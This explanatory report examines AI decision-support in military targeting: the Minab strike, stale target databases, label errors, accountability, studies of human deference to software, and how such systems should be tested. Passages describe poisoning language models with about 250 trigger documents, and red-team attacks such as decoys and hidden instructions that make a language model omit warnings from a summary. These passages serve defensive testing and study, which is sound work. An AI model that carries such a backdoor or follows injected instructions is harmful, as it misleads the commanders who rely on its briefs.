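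The two accounts are compatible, because people can trust software to catch an error it did not create. But the public still doesn't know whether an algorithm or a person moved the school up the list, or whether Claude processed the school's record. Whether the database's warnings appeared in Maven is also unclear. If they did, officers saw them and went ahead. If the warnings disappeared when the data moved between systems, staff may have taken the lack of an alert as reassurance.

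The investigating officer submitted a report in April. In mid-October the Pentagon planned to withhold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress include measures to force its release.

### Wrong labels in training data

Unlike a stale database entry, which is wrong about one building, a wrong label in training data can make an image recogniser misidentify a whole category of objects, such as the fuel canisters that Russian drones had learned to treat as targets in Zaporizhzhia.

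The damage done by wrong labels depends on how they are distributed. Suppose a training set has 1,000 pictures of water tankers, and tired annotators have marked 50 of them as missile launchers. If the 50 are scattered at random, the model still sees 19 correct examples for every wrong one and will probably learn what a tanker looks like. If the 50 are the only pictures taken in ports, the model may learn that a tanker in a port is a launcher. It may still get an excellent test score, because the same annotators probably labelled the test pictures.

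Errors like these are common even in widely used civilian datasets. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that on average at least 3.3 percent of test labels were wrong across ten such datasets. Military datasets may have fewer errors or more, but few outsiders can inspect them to find out.

### One source counted as two

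Suppose a commander thinks there is a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a building is an army depot. An informant then reports seeing ammunition there. If such a report is nine times as likely when a building is a depot as when it isn't, it multiplies the odds by nine, making them 9 to 9, or 50 percent. A second, independent report of the same quality would raise them to 81 to 9, or 90 percent.

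But the informant may have spoken to two agencies, each of which filed the story under its own number. Software that counts these reports as two sources will also calculate 90 percent, when the right answer is still 50 percent. If a force struck 100 such buildings, the commander would expect about 10 mistakes, but there would be about 50.

Double counting can be harder to spot than this. An analyst who has read the informant's report may look at a blurred photograph and write that it is "consistent with a depot". A language model may then summarise both documents as "multiple reports indicate a depot". The photograph may add a little, so the true probability is somewhere between 50 and 90 percent, but a reader can't work out where from the summary. NDTV reports that the Pentagon, in its new targeting doctrine, expects AI to corroborate information by comparing data from several platforms.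 This comparison is useful only if the platforms made separate observations.

Repeated reviews can create the same illusion. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) complained to Hegseth that the Minab school "continued to be revalidated" as a target after the analyst raised concerns. What the later reviewers looked at is not public, but if they only confirmed what the database already contained, their reviews added no evidence.

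### Poisoned data

An enemy can also corrupt data deliberately. It can poison training data by planting examples that give a model a hidden fault, often one that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For instance, a drone's recognition software might fail to detect any launcher with a certain pattern painted on its roof.

A small amount of planted data can corrupt a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models of several sizes on text that included documents pairing a trigger phrase with gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make every model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. The largest model had trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the planted documents made up about 0.00016 percent of its training text. Engineers had often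 assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large datasets safer.

The result also means that poisoned documents are harder to find by inspection in a larger dataset. If 250 of a million documents are poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 92 percent chance of containing at least one. If the same 250 are among 100 million documents, the chance falls to about 2.5 percent, and the inspector would still have to recognise the document as suspicious.

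The experiment is a limited guide to targeting. Gibberish is easy to notice, the models were small by current standards, and image recognisers may behave differently. An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set, which is easier with text from the open internet than with classified drone footage. There is no public case of poisoned training data leading to a mistaken strike. Enemies can corrupt current intelligence more simply with decoys or false radio messages, which work on people as well as software.

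### Keeping the source and date attached

The most basic remedy is for merged records to keep the fields they started with. The warehouse record might then look like this:

| Field | After the careless merge | With its provenance intact |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Army depot | Probably an army depot |
| Date | Updated 2021 | Photographed 2014, never rechecked |
| Sources | Two | One photograph, copied by a second agency |
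| Objections | None shown | Analyst saw delivery vans in 2020 |

Each original observation needs an identifier that every copy keeps, so that analysts do not count copies as separate observations. Objections to a target need a similar link. American targets already have "basic encyclopedia" numbers, so an analyst's comment about a target, written in any tool, could appear under that target's number. The people preparing the strike might then have seen the 2019 remark about the school.

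Records should also have expiry dates, after which the label reverts to "unverified". The period depends on how quickly the facts change. If 2 percent of warehouses change use each year and a force will accept errors in no more than 4 percent of its warehouse records, it has to recheck them about every two years. The recorded position of a missile truck might expire within minutes. Expiry should stop the record from moving forward until somebody checks it, because people in a hurry can easily dismiss a warning, as commanders reportedly did before Minab.

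Someone should compare the record with recent images before a strike on a fixed site. Intelligence officers are already expected to do this when DIA data is old, but The New York Times notes that the information sometimes goes unverified in the opening days of a war. The fuller vetting process is optional. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes the use of outdated intelligence at Minab as a failure to take all feasible precautions. A check is feasible when a commercial satellite image is enough. If each check took half an hour, 50 analysts could check 1,000 targets in one ten-hour day. Sites that need new images or informants take much longer, as the North Korean update showed, but planners could leave those sites off the first day's list. In a July letter, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) noted that the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

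No-strike lists give a second chance to catch the mistake if their compilers use different evidence from that used for the target lists. MIDB holds both kinds of list for the American military, so a school that staff never recorded as a school can be on a target list and missing from the no-strike list. WYSU (2026) reports that the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams helped compile the no-strike lists. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told AP that the centre's staff knew the list was out of date and that cuts to the centre stopped their work on updating it.

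Training data needs its own documentation. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2021) proposes a standard form covering details such as who collected the data, how they labelled it and what it is suitable for. For a model that recognises launchers, the form should include where and in which season the pictures were taken, and how often annotators disagreed. Anyone planning to use the model in a desert could then see whether all the pictures came from forests.

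In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and partners including agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand published *AI Data Security*, guidance for organisations including owners of national security systems. It recommends tracking where data came from, using digests to detect changes, and having trusted people digitally sign each revision. These measures make it harder to add poisoned data to a collection that has already passed inspection. But a signed entry for the Minab school would have passed every check, because nobody had tampered with it.

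### Could AI find the bad records?

Software may be better than people at the dull work of comparing thousands of old records with new images. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automatic check against public sites such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. In June the Pentagon introduced a similar project that uses AI agents. Since the Minab strike, Palantir has added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for anything that should disqualify it. Someone familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures.

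The potential benefit is large. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are civilian buildings, and the software flags nine of them along with 5 percent of the genuine military sites. Reviewers would have about 59 cases to examine closely instead of 1,000, and could spend hours on each. Minab looks like an easy case for such a tool, because an AP analysis described by KTNV found that features visible from the air could have identified the school, and other sites struck that day, as civilian.

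Checking targets against public maps would be much harder in places where those maps are poor. An enemy could also label a missile depot as a school on a public map, so a flagged target should get a closer look rather than be removed automatically.

In the invented example, the software still fails to flag one civilian building in ten. Staff may look at those buildings less carefully than they would have without the software if they believe it has checked everything, which is roughly what some Central Command personnel reportedly expected of Maven. The screen should therefore list which images and maps the software compared, with their dates, and say "no conflict found" instead of "verified".

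## When is the person who approves a strike accountable for it?

An officer who approves a target because the software has supposedly checked it has still made the decision to approve it. Whether the officer is also to blame if the strike kills civilians is a separate question, though people use the word "responsible" both for making the decision and for being to blame.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

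In the invented port-town strike that destroyed a water tanker and killed two people, four questions can have different answers.

- Who caused it? The analyst who accepted the wrong label, the commander and the aircrew all did, and so did the software that produced the label.
- Who was formally responsible? The commander, because the rules assigned the decision to that post.
- Who is blameworthy? Anyone who acted wrongly given what they knew or should have found out, perhaps the manager who chose a screen that showed only the top label. It may be nobody.
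- Who has to answer for it? Anyone whom a superior, investigator or court can require to explain their actions, and who may face consequences.

After the mistaken Kabul strike of 2021, it was clear which commanders were formally responsible. But the inspector general found no crime, and that December the Pentagon announced that it would discipline no one.

### Commanders, crimes and states

Command responsibility makes superiors liable for crimes their subordinates commit. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, set out the duty to prevent and report breaches of the law. Superiors are liable if they knew, or had information from which they should have concluded, that a subordinate was going to commit a breach, and they failed to take feasible steps to stop it. The United States has not ratified the protocol but recognises command responsibility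 in its own military law. The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, treats the two articles as the legal basis for accountability when AI recommends a target.

The doctrine is hard to apply to software because a program is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. If the analyst and the aircrew honestly believed the tanker was a launcher, there may be no crime for which their superior could be liable. A commander who personally ordered the strike could still be guilty, but a prosecutor would have to prove what the commander knew or intended.

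Whether an attack is a war crime depends partly on the attacker's state of mind, which lawyers call the mental element. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, an attack on civilians is a war crime if the attacker means to direct it at civilians. An attack on a military target is a war crime if the attacker knows that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive. A commander who sincerely mistakes a school for a barracks has neither state of mind. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, could also suffice for the crime of attacking civilians, but that negligence could not.

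Whether anyone is guilty can therefore depend on what the screen displays. If commanders knew before the Minab strike that their records were badly out of date and bypassed the warnings, as officials told CNN, a prosecutor could argue that they were reckless. If the warnings were lost before reaching them, they might have been negligent at most. National military law can punish less serious faults. American courts-martial, for example, can convict service members of dereliction of duty through neglect.

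States are responsible for what their armed forces do, even when soldiers exceed their orders, and a victim does not have to identify a guilty individual. But the state must have broken the law, and a force that took every feasible precaution may not have done so. Compensation is difficult to get because international courts generally need a state's consent to hear a case and national courts often grant foreign governments immunity. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, but insisted that the payment was voluntary. It later agreed to pay $28 million for damage to the building. The CIA dismissed one mid-level officer and reprimanded six other employees.

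### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because nobody has enough control over their behaviour to be blamed for it. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who may have warned that the weapon would sometimes attack the wrong target and could not foresee everything it would learn. It would also be unfair to blame the commander, who could not predict or control the weapon's choice of target. Blaming the machine would make no sense, because nothing done to it would count as punishment. Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

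Defenders of these weapons usually reply that the commander chose to use them. A driver who knows that the car's brakes fail on one trip in fifty is to blame for setting out, even if nobody could have predicted that they would fail on that trip. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution in the law of armed conflict all presuppose that attackers can foresee well enough how a system will perform. Someone who uses a system without that knowledge has already failed to meet those duties.

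This reply works if the commander had an alternative and knew, or should have known, that the tool was unreliable. It is weaker if testers reported that a recogniser was right 99 percent of the time, but it failed on a kind of lorry nobody had thought to test. The testers may be at fault, or nobody may be. Ordinary weapons have the same problem: a well-maintained missile can malfunction and kill someone without anyone having done wrong. But AI could make such cases more common, and it can spread small faults among clerks, engineers, testers and officers who each did a passable job.

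With decision-support systems, someone always approves the target and can be named in the report, but that person may have had no fair chance to spot the error.

### Who ends up taking the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an accident involving automation, the nearest human operator may take the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

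In the port-town log, the analyst accepted the launcher label after six seconds without enlarging the image, and a hurried inquiry might stop there. But if the unit expected each analyst to clear 4,000 images in an eight-hour shift, or about one every seven seconds, the analyst was working at roughly the speed the unit had set. Something similar happened with real weapons in 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings, which the crews may not have chosen.

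Senior people, on the other hand, may be able to avoid blame by pointing to the software's recommendation. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, points out that commanders who trust their own judgement and turn out to be wrong may look negligent, while those who follow the AI can say they used the most advanced tool available. Approving a doubtful target may therefore be the safest choice for their careers. People may also defer to a machine because sharing the decision with it makes them feel less guilty if things go wrong. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues call this "moral buffering" in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* The same institution could excuse a colonel because the software recommended the target and punish a sergeant for failing to catch the software's mistake.

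### Human judgment or human control?

The United States backs the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which appears in Directive 3000.09. NATO's principles also refer to appropriate judgment and care. Britain's JSP 936 uses "appropriate human oversight", although another British policy document uses "meaningful human control". According to The Cove, 42 states supported meaningful human control in a joint statement to the UN talks on autonomous weapons in September 2025. Australia did not join them, and has instead co-sponsored papers with the United States and Britain.

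Human Rights Watch wants meaningful human control over all AI systems used in military operations, including software that only advises. In its view, that means keeping the systems' speed and scale within what their users can mentally handle. It wants a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states put this and other safeguards in place.

The practical difference between judgment and control is greatest for autonomous weapons. A commander can exercise judgment entirely before launch, by deciding where a weapon may go and what it may attack. "Control" suggests that someone can still understand and change what the weapon does after launch, although some supporters of control would accept strict limits set in advance.

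In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States argued that control was the wrong thing to demand, because an operator could control every function of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment if they reflexively pressed a button whenever the system recommended a strike. This good argument also undermines the common defence of targeting software, that a human makes the final decision. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher who studies AI governance, similarly told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times.

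Like the language used after the Shenzhen talks, neither phrase sets a minimum standard for a review.

### Do people defer to the software?

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, can be just as deadly. It is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when that advice is better than one's own judgement. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

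Horowitz and Kahn tested how about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, respond to advice. After five practice rounds, each participant completed ten more in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, and the researchers described its source as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Participants could keep their first answer or change it.

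People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate was highest, at 25 percent, among people who knew somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most background. This suggests that a little knowledge of AI makes people more willing to follow its advice. But these rates include good changes as well as bad ones, so they do not measure automation bias directly. Among participants who had done poorly in practice, those with more background in AI used its advice better. About half of the changes made by those with the least background were correct, compared with nearly 70 percent for those with the most.

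For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice themselves. When the AI was wrong in those rounds, cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and civilians about 18 percent, after adjustment for differences such as skill at the task. The paper's lower figures of 3.9 and 9 percent are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right.

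The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, but this figure probably overstates their distrust. Four of the nine equally likely conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each should have received it about 524 times. The analysis covers 516 rounds, so it seems to include those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

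The comparison between cadets and civilians has weaknesses too. The civilians took the test in 2022, before chatbots became widely popular, and the cadets were earning extra course credit in a setting where nobody could get hurt.

A study with Israeli military personnel came closer to real targeting. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of an AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 participants, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians might be harmed. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave them more detailed information. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026),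 Shereshevsky reports that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limits.

Reviewers who trust people more than software could still miss mistakes by approving too many strikes from both sources. An explanation that makes them more willing to approve the software's targets is an improvement only if those targets are correct.

Dobos and colleagues found that labels like those an image recogniser would produce had no detectable effect on trainee officers' decisions to shoot. They showed 81 Australian trainees 12 video clips, each about 20 seconds long, in which someone approached friendly troops, and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had correct labels, some had incorrect ones, and others had none. The result may not apply to a commander reading a one-page brief, who often has nothing else to look at, because the trainees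 could see for themselves whether the person was holding a rifle or a camera. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

These results are good evidence that soldiers do not inevitably approve whatever a machine proposes, but weaker evidence of how they would behave in a busy headquarters. The cadets and trainees made only ten or twelve decisions each, rather than hundreds per shift after weeks of seeing the software get things right. A 2016 research review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that people make more automation-bias errors with tools that are consistently accurate than with tools whose accuracy varies. If that holds for targeting, better software could make the people reviewing its proposals less likely to notice its remaining mistakes.

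### What was reported about Lavender

The best-known claim that human review became a formality concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that marks individuals as suspected militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham made the claim in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender reportedly marked some 37,000 Palestinians. In an extract published by Longreads (2024), one officer describes spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the person was male. Early in the war, the army reportedly did not require officers to examine the intelligence behind the software's choices. The investigation put Lavender's error rate at 10 percent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024).

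One person spending 20 seconds on each name could go through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the 10 percent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target was male would not have identified any of the men wrongly listed. The 3,700 figure is not an estimate of deaths, because Israel did not necessarily attack everyone on the list.

According to The Cove, Israel's military acknowledged that Lavender exists but called it "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". The military said its systems assist human analysts without replacing them, and dismissed the investigation's figures as "baseless in fact". The Foreign Service Journal (2026) notes that it also denied having a kill list. *What is Human in Judgment?* says the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. Citing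 a later Washington Post investigation, it attributes how Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels commanders accepted.

Who deserves blame depends on how long the reviews took and why, which outsiders cannot establish without the records. If officers rushed their reviews against orders, they may be at fault. If commanders authorised a 20-second check although they knew that one name in ten was wrong, the errors resulted from policy, and most of the responsibility lies with the people who set it. The Cove argues that, even on Israel's account, the army's procedures were not documented well enough to withstand independent review.

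### How to tell whether a review is real

A military could check whether its reviewers are in a position to exercise judgment. The table lists six possible measures and how each can mislead.

| What a real review needs | What to measure | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to refuse | How often reviewers refuse or delay a target, and how often superiors overrule them | Reviewers may have the right to refuse but fear using it |
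| Information | Whether the screen shows sources, dates, doubts and alternative labels, and whether reviewers open them | Opening a document is not the same as reading it |
| Time | The typical and shortest review times for each kind of target | A brief may stay open while the reviewer does something else |
| Training | Whether reviewers can spot the known faults of the current software version | A certificate may show only attendance |
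| Willingness to reject | The rejection rate, compared with an independent estimate of the error rate | A low rate may mean that the software is accurate |
| Ability to catch errors | The share of planted wrong targets that reviewers reject | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |

Reviewers need the authority to refuse lawful targets as well as mistaken ones. Shereshevsky points out that the law of armed conflict permits attacks on enemy forces but does not oblige anyone to carry them out. Reviewers must also be free to act on doubts that do not fit a checklist. Military Times recounts how Nick Ellison, an American squad leader, encountered two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. He saw panic in one man's face and ordered his soldiers to hold fire, and the men turned out to be celebrating their brother's wedding.

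The Cove suggests procedures that would make some of these conditions routine. For strikes above a set level of risk, a second person would have to agree. The commander's lawyer would ask whether the target is lawful on the evidence "independent of the AI", and what the commander would ask if given ten more seconds. An operator would read out the software's confidence score, the model's name and any doubts about the data, and the commander would acknowledge each one. People could come to follow such a script without thinking, so its value depends on whether those who use it catch more mistakes.

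A rejection rate means little without knowing how many recommendations were wrong. If reviewers reject 3 percent of recommendations and an independent check finds that 10 percent were wrong, the reviewers approved at least 7 mistakes in every 100 recommendations. If only 1 percent were wrong, the same reviewers may have caught every mistake and also rejected a few correct recommendations.

Planting errors tests more directly whether a reviewer catches them. Airports test screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. A military could add 50 wrong targets to a reviewer's queue, preferably in an exercise. In live operations, it would need a reliable block to keep any planted target from reaching a weapon.

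If reviewers catch 20 of the 50 planted errors, and real errors are about as hard to spot, roughly 60 of every 100 real errors would pass. Because the test is small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 72. Testers also need to know how many good targets the reviewers rejected, because someone who rejected 40 percent of all targets at random would also catch about 20 of the planted errors.

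Testers could then change one condition at a time. If reviewers catch 20 planted errors with two minutes per target and 35 with ten, the shorter limit is making them miss errors they could have found. If extra time makes no difference but showing the software's second most likely label does, the force should change the screen first.

Reviewers who know they are being tested this way may be more careful than usual. Frequent planted errors can also keep reviewers unusually alert. In a 2005 laboratory study of visual search by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7 percent of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, but 30 percent when they appeared in only 1 percent. Accurate software makes few errors, so its reviewers might miss more of them than a test with many planted errors would suggest.

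Planting errors also cannot expose the "triage trap" that War on the Rocks describes, because a reviewer who catches all 50 still cannot choose an option the software never showed.

### Developers and the people who set thresholds

An engineer who builds a faulty recogniser will rarely be guilty of a war crime, because a prosecutor would have to connect the engineer's knowledge or intent to an unlawful attack. Civil claims are difficult too. Under the US Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a military supplier is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not. This gives companies a reason to disclose known faults, but less reason to look for others. The Pentagon could use its contracts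 to require developers to search for faults, report them promptly and answer investigators' questions after a mistaken strike.

The officials who set how confident the software must be before it proposes a target make some of the most consequential decisions. Suppose the software proposes 400 targets at a confidence threshold of 0.90, of which 20 are wrong, and 1,000 targets at a threshold of 0.70, of which 150 are wrong. If reviewers catch 40 percent of the errors in both cases, they approve 12 wrong targets at 0.90 and 90 at 0.70. Lowering the threshold caused the 78 additional mistakes, since the reviewers were equally good at catching errors each time.

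Real thresholds are usually secret. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) cites a former British officer with Israeli military contacts who claims that Israel's target officers accept a probability of about 80 percent. The figure comes from a single source, and a score of 80 percent does not necessarily mean an 80 percent chance of being right. If it did, about 20 of every 100 targets with that score would be wrong before anyone reviewed them.

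Commanders also decide how much civilian harm to accept, and software then applies their limit to every target. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany have explored a stricter rule for strikes that rely on decision-support software. It would presume a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed number. It would be easier to check than a general duty to avoid excessive harm, but Shereshevsky acknowledges that it could encourage defenders to place more of their forces among civilians.

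Whoever sets a threshold or a harm limit should have to sign for it, as a commander signs for a strike, and record how many mistakes and civilian deaths they expect from it. After a mistaken strike, investigators could then question that person as well as the analyst who had seven seconds to look at the picture.

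## How should these systems be tested, and by whom?

An official who signs for a confidence threshold needs a good estimate of how many wrong targets it will produce, and that estimate has to come from testing. The Pentagon tests weapons in several ways, and each misses problems that another would catch.

### What different tests can find

Engineers do developmental testing while building a system, to check that it meets its technical specifications. In operational testing, ordinary service members use the system in conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the Washington watchdog group POGO, explains that operational testing is meant to find out whether a weapon will be useful in combat, which meeting the specifications does not guarantee.

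In a legal review, military lawyers judge whether a force could use a new weapon lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I and Pentagon policy both require such reviews, but lawyers disagree about whether the duty extends to software that only recommends targets. A red team tests the system by playing the enemy and trying to make it fail.

The table applies these tests to the software in the port-town example.

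| Test | Who does it | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental | Engineers, including the supplier's | The recogniser confuses tankers with launchers in poor light | Analysts accept labels after six seconds |
| Operational | Ordinary users, with testers watching | Staff approve more wrong labels when the queue is long | Rare faults and tricks nobody tried |
| Legal review | Military lawyers | Commanders cannot restrict the software to places where it is reliable | Any fault the testers did not measure |
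| Red-teaming | People playing the enemy | A painted pattern hides a launcher | How often ordinary faults occur |

### A red-team exercise, step by step

The team starts by defining the harm specifically, because "unsafe" is too vague to test. For the port-town software, the team can test whether the commander ever receives a brief that identifies a civilian lorry as a launcher without mentioning any doubt.

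Next, the team chooses its attackers and decides what each can reach and how much each knows about the model. One might have only paint and plywood, while another can plant text in messages the force will intercept, and a third works for the supplier and can alter training data. If the attackers know more than a real enemy would, they will find faults faster, but their success rate will make the danger look greater than it is.

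The attackers then target the data, the model and the operators together. Decoys, camouflage or small changes in an object's appearance can deceive image recognition. A language model may follow instructions hidden in a document it is summarising. ARI adds that an enemy can change its behaviour to mislead software that has learned its habits.

Including the operators in a test can change which fault looks worst. Suppose a decoy fools the recogniser in 30 of 100 attempts, but analysts notice 24 of the errors, so six reach the commander. Hidden text makes the language model leave out a warning in eight of 100 attempts, but nobody notices, so all eight errors reach the commander. A team that tested only the models would have given the decoy priority.

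The team grades each fault by how much harm it could do, how easily an enemy could cause it and how likely staff are to catch it. Engineers then fix the worst faults, and the team retests with attacks the engineers have not seen. New attacks are needed because, if the engineers add 50 pictures of the decoy to the training data, the model may learn to recognise only those pictures. The team should also repeat the ordinary tests, because a model retrained to reject decoys may start to miss real launchers.

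Before the exercise begins, someone should write down which findings would stop the system from entering service and who has the power to stop it. If that person is the manager responsible for delivering the software on time, a serious finding may be treated as a future improvement. A senior commander may need to overrule a halt in an emergency, but should do so in writing, with the findings attached.

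In one exercise that Pentagon officials have described publicly, more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three language models, according to Fox, in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*. The models summarised clinical notes and ran an advisory chatbot. The participants found more than 800 "potential vulnerabilities and biases" (Defense One, *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services*, 2025). The count doesn't show how often the models would fail in a clinic, because the participants were trying to make them fail and would probably have found more with more time.

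### Why benchmarks say little about a headquarters

Developers usually compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with agreed answers. Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey argue in *Testing the Limits* that benchmarks are little help in predicting how a model will perform in a military hierarchy under time pressure. They want states to test the model together with its data, its screens, the people using it, their chain of command and the pace of their work.

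Benchmarks don't measure how rank and routine can turn a small model error into a large one. A junior analyst who doubts a label may hesitate to contradict software that a general has praised. As a brief containing that label moves up the chain of command, each reader may assume that someone below has checked it.

A model with a better accuracy score can lead to more mistakes. Suppose one model is right about 95 of 100 targets but reports the same confidence for all of them, so staff catch only one of its five errors. Another is right about 92 but reports lower confidence for targets it is more likely to get wrong, and staff catch five of its eight errors. Staff would then miss four errors with the first model and three with the second.

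Benchmark results also go out of date. In August 2026 Kane and Chaudhry cited results from HalluLens, a test in which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Those results come from an April 2025 paper, so they are weak evidence about the models now in Maven. The wide range is still a good reason not to assume that a model reliable at one task will be reliable at another.

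Figures for time saved have a different weakness, which is that they don't measure whether faster checks are as thorough. According to Shoker and Dorsey, the Pentagon says AI tools cut the time needed to validate information about civilian surroundings by 97 percent in an Army exercise. At that rate, a two-hour check would take less than four minutes, but it might find fewer schools.

The Pentagon has recognised part of the problem. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that in March 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, asked companies for a system that could compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. The system should also simulate stress and failing networks, and run automated attacks. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* adds that the benchmarks for the project, called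 Mystic Depot, should be hard to game and cover secret and top-secret work. If built well, the system could show whether a headquarters makes fewer mistakes with the software than without it, which is the most useful thing to find out. But the March notice was only a request for proposals, and Maven had by then helped to plan thousands of strikes.

### How many trials are enough?

A perfect score in a short test is only limited evidence that software is reliable. If software is wrong 1 percent of the time, the chance that it gets 300 independent cases right in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Testers who see no failures in 300 trials can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below about 1 percent. More generally, when a test has no failures, the upper limit on the error rate at that confidence level is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

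The last column of the table shows how many mistakes a system with the highest plausible error rate would make over 13,000 targets, the number in the Iran campaign.

| Trials with no failures | Highest plausible error rate | Mistakes in 13,000 targets |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 9.5% | about 1,240 |
| 300 | 1% | about 130 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 13 |

These are upper limits, and the software may make far fewer mistakes. But a commander who wants to rule out more than about a dozen mistakes in a campaign of that size needs thousands of trials without a failure. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to support an error rate below 1 percent from 300 to about 473.

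The calculation works only if the trials are independent. If the 300 images show ten trucks, each filmed 30 times from nearly the same angle, the test may provide little more evidence than ten trials would. After ten successes in ten trials, an error rate as high as 26 percent is still plausible.

A test set should be large enough to give statistically meaningful results and representative of the full data set, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). For targeting, matching the full data set isn't enough, because that data may itself come from a different part of the world than the one where the system will be used.

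### When the theatre or the model changes

Suppose 270 of the 300 clean trials took place in deserts and 30 in port towns. The trials support an error rate below about 1 percent for that mix of places. If the next war is fought entirely in port towns, only 30 trials are relevant, and the same software could plausibly have an error rate as high as 9.5 percent. Testers therefore need to report results separately for each kind of place, target and weather.

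Replacing the model weakens the evidence even if the location stays the same, because all 300 trials tested the old model. Testers can save some work by running both models on the same fresh images and checking only those on which they disagree. Suppose the models disagree on 200 of 10,000 images, and analysts find that the old model was right on 120 of them and the new one on 80. The new model makes 40 more errors, so its error rate is 0.4 percentage points higher. Analysts don't have to check the other 9,800 images, because where the models agree, they are either both right or both wrong.

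This method reveals only the differences between the models. If both have the same fault, they will give the same wrong answer, and the testers won't see it. The testers also need to know the old model's error rate, and they have to test again with operators if the new model words its briefs differently.

Kane and Chaudhry argue that systems now change too often to be tested once and then used indefinitely. There are also more models to test. They report that on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of leading AI models on its most highly classified networks to eight. Testing one model from each supplier with 300 team trials in each of five theatres would take 12,000 trials, and every major update would require more.

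### What fits into 30 days

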